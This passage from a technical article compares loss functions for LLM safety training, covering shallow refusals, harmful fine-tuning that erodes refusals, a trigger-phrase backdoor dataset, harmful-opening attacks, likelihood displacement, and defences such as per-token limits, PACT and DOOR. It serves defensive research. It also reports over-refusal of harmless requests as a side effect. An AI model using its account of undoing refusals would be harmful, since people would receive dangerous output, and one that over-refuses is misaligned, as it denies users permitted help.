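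Qi and colleagues changed the training data so that the model would refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They trained it further on 256 dangerous requests, and half of the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The rate of harmful output then fell to 2.8 percent when the answer began with five harmful tokens and to 4.5 percent when it began with 40. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. They used ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the fix did not require changing the order of summing and nonlinearity.

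### Why the order is not the main cause

Supervised fine-tuning adds up the log-probabilities of the training text. Nothing in that sum saturates, so good tokens can't stop the loss from correcting a bad one. If such compensation were the main cause of shallow safety training, supervised fine-tuning shouldn't have this problem.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that predictability suppresses the gradients of a reply's later tokens in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", even a base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, and the same applies to the later tokens of a harmful answer. Easily predicted tokens have small gradients because the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the model's raw score for the token, before conversion to a probability) is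 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The slope is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.3, and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In practice, Lyu and colleagues count probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the slope is still 0.5. So the effect is real but probably weaker than the theorem suggests.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion from an objective that contains no log-sigmoid. The objective, which is minimised, is the expected harm of a whole response plus a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. Let h be the expected harm given the text so far. The gradient at a position depends on how much h varies with the next token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. If one leads to an h of 0 and the other to an h of 1, the standard deviation of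 h is 0.5. If they lead to 0.90 and 0.92, it is 0.01, and Young's upper limit on the gradient is 50 times smaller. The gradient is zero once the earlier text has settled whether the response is harmful.

This explains why refusals are shallow, but it doesn't imply that late tokens never receive a gradient. If an answer is harmless until a wrong dose at token 150, the choice of that token changes h a lot, so the gradient there can be large. Young's result also concerns text the model writes itself, whereas DPO trains on a fixed rejected response and applies the same slope to all of its token scores, including those after the harm is determined.

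The data may contribute too. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often in the early tokens.

Saturation could still make matters worse. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO and NPO, which both sum before applying the nonlinearity, mainly changed the first few tokens. Supervised training on refusals that follow a harmful opening had a more even effect, but those openings also exposed the model to refusals at later positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

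### Holding the first tokens in place

The best-known per-token loss in safety work addresses a different problem, which arises when companies let customers fine-tune safety-trained models on their own data. A few harmful examples can undo the models' refusals. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, six training steps raised the share of harmful outputs from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

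Their loss for such fine-tuning is

loss = −(2/beta₁) · log σ(beta₁ · log-ratio₁) − … − (2/betaₙ) · log σ(betaₙ · log-ratioₙ).

The reference model is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, and each position has its own beta. The gradient equals that of ordinary fine-tuning, with each token multiplied by the weight

2σ(−beta · log-ratio).

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and every weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token's log-ratio reaches 2, which makes the token 7.4 times as probable as before, its weight is 0.04 if beta is 2 and 0.90 if beta is 0.1. A large beta therefore keeps the probabilities at a position close to their starting values, while a small beta lets them change freely. Saturation can stop DPO from correcting a bad token, but here it protects the model from training text that may itself be harmful.

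Qi and colleagues set beta to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose the safety-trained model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts. If beta were 2 for that first token, the weight would fall to 0.04 by the time fine-tuning raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.0007.

Unlike the per-step form, a sum-first loss can't limit some positions strictly and others loosely, because it applies a single beta to the total. If beta is 0.1 and the other tokens don't change, the probability of "Sure" could rise to 0.9 with training still at 57 percent of its initial strength. If beta is 2, training on a 200-token answer would nearly stop once each token had become 1 percent more probable, so the model could hardly learn anything.

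The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Per-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples of unconditional obedience | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
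| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The model still learned the harmless tasks almost as well. It scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on summaries and 98.5 instead of 99.1 on database queries. The drop was larger in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent.

An appendix varies beta. All four settings below apply the nonlinearity to each token:

| Beta | Harmful outputs after training on 100 harmful answers | Accuracy after training on GSM8K |
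|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 2 for four tokens, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Setting beta to 0.1 for every token gave almost no protection against the harmful answers, so applying the function to each token isn't enough. Setting beta to 2 for every token gave the best protection but left the model far worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning, when its accuracy was 25.5 percent.

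The result also depended on warm-up, in which Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Every weight is 1 at first, so large early steps can break the refusals before the limits take effect. Without warm-up, the rate of harmful outputs rose from 4.6 to 29.1 percent after training on the harmful answers, and from 8.1 to 69.6 percent after training on unconditional obedience. Warm-up alone didn't help against the harmful answers, since ordinary fine-tuning with warm-up still ended at 89.4 percent.

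The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, which has no saturating function around its log-probabilities. The experiments therefore show that tight limits on early tokens work, but they don't compare the two orders of summing and nonlinearity. There is a similar gap in the evidence for defences that strengthen a model before customers fine-tune it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had validated a group of these defences only with supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear how well they work with reinforcement learning or DPO.

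### Protecting a list of words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular tokens at every position, rather than whichever tokens occupy the first five positions. They compared a safety-trained model with its base model on refusals and listed the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and the comma.

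These entries strongly influence refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising the logits of all 50 by 5 reduced the share of dangerous requests that led to harmful output from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. When 50 random entries were raised instead, the share was 35.0 percent. Blocking the original 50 entries altogether increased it only to 41.5 percent.

Their method, PACT, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

loss = cross-entropy + 3 · (average over positions of the KL divergence on the 50 entries).

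The divergence gives more weight to entries that safety training raised more. Good tokens elsewhere can't switch off the divergence, just as they can't switch off TAB-PO's separate penalty.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss of Qi and colleagues on newer models. They fine-tuned on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs on HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests:

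| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Loss of Qi and colleagues | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

The per-token loss still helped, but far less than in the original experiments. It also prevented Qwen2.5-7B from learning the task, leaving accuracy at 56.0 percent, about the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 81.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 80.9 percent for PACT. The per-token loss looked better on StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, but only for Qwen2.5-7B, where 10.9 percent of outputs were harmful, compared with 71.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 61.3 and 81.5 percent.

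Some of the gap may come from measurement. Qi and colleagues counted an output as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm scores, while Wang and colleagues used a smaller judge model, Llama Guard 3. The later runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Even so, the 4.6 percent figure is a poor guide to how the loss performs on other models and data.

PACT's ablation casts some doubt on whether a few tokens explain its success. On a news-classification task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left 73.0 percent harmful outputs on HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to the 50 entries lowered this only to 69.0 percent, and weighting the entries lowered it to 51.5 percent. The largest drop, to 10.5 percent, came from changing the reference model's input. After a harmful prompt and the start of a harmful answer, even a safety-trained reference model gives refusal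 words little probability, so PACT mixes in its predictions from the answer without the prompt. The effectiveness of a per-token limit therefore depends on how good the reference model's probabilities are at that position.

### Harmful tokens that look ordinary

Both methods protect refusals, whose wording is predictable. A wrong dose or a destructive flag is harder to catch because it may have an ordinary log-ratio, and a per-step loss has no other information about a token. With beta at 1 and each token in the appropriate half of a pair, the earlier examples get these weights:

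| Token | Log-ratio | Per-step weight |
|---|---|---|
| "take" instead of "not", in a rejected response | +0.18 | 0.54 |
| "--delete", in a rejected response | +0.03 | 0.51 |
| "commence" instead of "start", in a preferred response | −4.61 | 0.99 |

A token that training hasn't moved gets 0.50, so the two harmful tokens get almost no extra attention. The harmless synonym gets nearly twice as much.

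Measurements on real models support this distinction between unusual and harmful tokens. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for tokens that a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does when answering dangerous requests. The most frequent were the end-of-text token, brackets, line breaks and other formatting.

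Such tokens can still affect safety. When Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of the favoured tokens during generation, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B continued a harmful opening fell from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent. A line break may be a point where an answer either turns into a refusal or continues, even though the line break itself is harmless. A loss that responds to log-ratios could therefore help preserve refusals even if it doesn't measure whether content is harmful.

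The label is a further limit because it applies to the whole response. Suppose the rejected response is a 200-token answer with one destructive flag. At the start of training, a per-step loss pushes all 200 tokens down with a weight of 0.5, so the flag gets half a percent of the total push. The other tokens also occur in preferred responses, where the loss pushes them up, so over many pairs the pushes on them partly cancel. This cancellation separates the flag from the other tokens only if the flag occurs in enough pairs, and a rare but serious fault may occur in just one.

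The per-step loss can do more damage to the harmless words. For the rejected response alone, with beta at 1, the sum-first weight falls to 0.05 once each of the 200 tokens has become about 1.5 percent less probable. A per-step weight falls to 0.05 only when its own token has become 19 times less probable. The sum-first loss therefore stops early, which spares both the harmless words and the flag. A larger beta makes the per-step loss stop sooner. At a beta of 4, each weight reaches 0.05 when its token is about half as probable as before, which fits TNPO's good retention of other knowledge in the unlearning experiments.

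Penalising every word reduces a model's general utility under either order. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found that NPO, a sum-first loss, reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11 in one unlearning task. They then had ChatGPT-4 mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74 percent, because the model also forgot the ordinary words around them. Adding a term that trains on the ordinary words slowed the decline considerably. Knowing which token is at fault is therefore useful, but penalising only that token can still affect others through the model's shared parameters.

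### When the preferred answer loses probability

A preference loss can also fail when responses are too short for tokens to compensate for one another. DPO rewards widening the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can widen while both become less probable. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this **likelihood displacement** in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

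In one experiment, researchers trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses such as "Yes" or "No". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

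Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also raise the logit of "Yes". In a simplified model, each word has a position on a line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and a training step of size s changes each word's logit by s times its position. Raising "No" relative to "Never" requires a positive s. The logit of "No" then falls by s and that of "Never" falls by 2s, so the gap grows as intended, while the logit of "Yes" rises by s. Real models represent words with thousands of numbers instead of one, but Razin and colleagues derive the same mechanism. When the preferred and rejected responses are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may favour something else.

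When each response is one token long, a loss that compares the responses position by position gives the same result whether it sums before or after applying the nonlinearity. A loss that applies a separate function to each response's token would behave somewhat differently. If the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, its log-ratio would be −3.5, and with beta at 0.1 its weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.59. This increase would counter the drop only modestly, and it would come from separating the two responses rather than the tokens within them.

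Razin and colleagues found the safety problem when they trained on full-length responses. They used DPO to train two models to refuse dangerous requests, with pairs of responses that the models had generated. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT.

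Choosing better pairs solved the problem. Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving a for the preferred response and b for the rejected one, and compute

similarity score = a · b − a · a.

A pair with a high score is likely to cause displacement. Training on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

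Later work treats displacement as an unsolved problem. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace it to losses that specify the difference between two responses but not how the model should behave on each one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

But displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a loss with a stronger limit on drift, found a large fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO and under SafeDPO, a version adapted for safety. Models trained with either method still achieved top scores for harmlessness, but their responses were lower in quality and they refused more harmless requests. Whether a model becomes dangerous or merely unhelpful depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

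### Harm that depends on the whole response

There is also a case for judging a response as a whole. Suppose an answer says "Take 50 mg" and continues "is what the old leaflet wrongly said; the correct dose is 5 mg". The token "50" looks catastrophic when it appears, but the later tokens compensate by correcting the dose, so a loss that kept lowering the probability of "50" would be wrong.

Young shows how to assign harm to individual tokens while accounting for what follows. The harm of a finished response equals the average harm of all responses plus the sum of the changes in expected harm at each token. In the example, expected harm might start at 0.02, rise to 0.60 at "50" and fall back to 0.02 as the correction appears, so the changes sum to zero. But estimating these changes requires sampling many continuations for each token.

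Another reason to sum first is that harm can be spread over many tokens, as in the slanted summary of a drug trial, and a sum-first loss is more sensitive to many small errors.

Putting more training pressure on particular words also has side effects. "I" and "can" are on PACT's list of protected entries, and both are common in harmless answers, so a model that learns to produce refusal words more readily may produce them in the wrong place.

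### Matching the loss to the problem

For refusals, one remedy is to remove the saturation instead of moving it. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO stops raising the probability of a refusal soon after the refusal pulls ahead of the harmful answer. Their method, DOOR, trains on the refusal with cross-entropy, whose weight is always 1, and applies NPO to the harmful answer. It also trains on refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer.

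A second version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to tokens that a DPO-trained model favours more than the reference model does. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities and raises it to the power of 1/5, so a token that is 32 times as probable gets a weight of 2. The results on Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | Harmful output after a harmful opening | Refusals on XSTest, a test of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
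| Original model | 54.7% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% |
| Supervised, with harmful openings | 7.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from supervised training with harmful openings. Token weights added a little more protection, but they also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even W-DOOR lowered the success rate only from 52.1 to 44.7 percent.

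Other recent methods also place the safety signal more deliberately. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the penalty on tokens that carry the refusal and lowers it on the rest. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it decides. The safety-trained version then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and differs most near the decision. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that many DPO pipelines reinforce refusals that are unnatural for the model, and chooses preferred responses that are both safe and informative.

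The choice of loss depends on where the harm is and on what the training data say about it:

| Safety problem | Suitable training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning erodes the opening of a refusal | Per-token limits with a large beta on early positions | Much weaker results on some newer models |
| The model continues a harmful answer once it has begun | Refusals placed after harmful openings, with a loss that doesn't saturate | Can increase refusals of harmless requests |
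| One known token does the damage | A corrected version of the response, with extra weight or a separate penalty on the changed token | Someone has to locate the fault and confirm the label |
| A slant runs through the whole response | A sum-first loss or a score for the whole response | Good tokens can hide a single bad one |
| The preferred and rejected responses are nearly alike, and both are refusals | Removing such pairs | Leaves less data to train on |

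Similar responses need different treatment when one contains a known fault. Razin and colleagues had good reason to remove pairs of refusals that differ slightly in wording, because the model can learn little from them. A correct answer and a copy with the wrong dose may also get a high similarity score, but they differ at exactly the token that needs correcting. Developers who filter by similarity should therefore check for such pairs before discarding data, and add a direct penalty if the correct dose becomes less probable during training.
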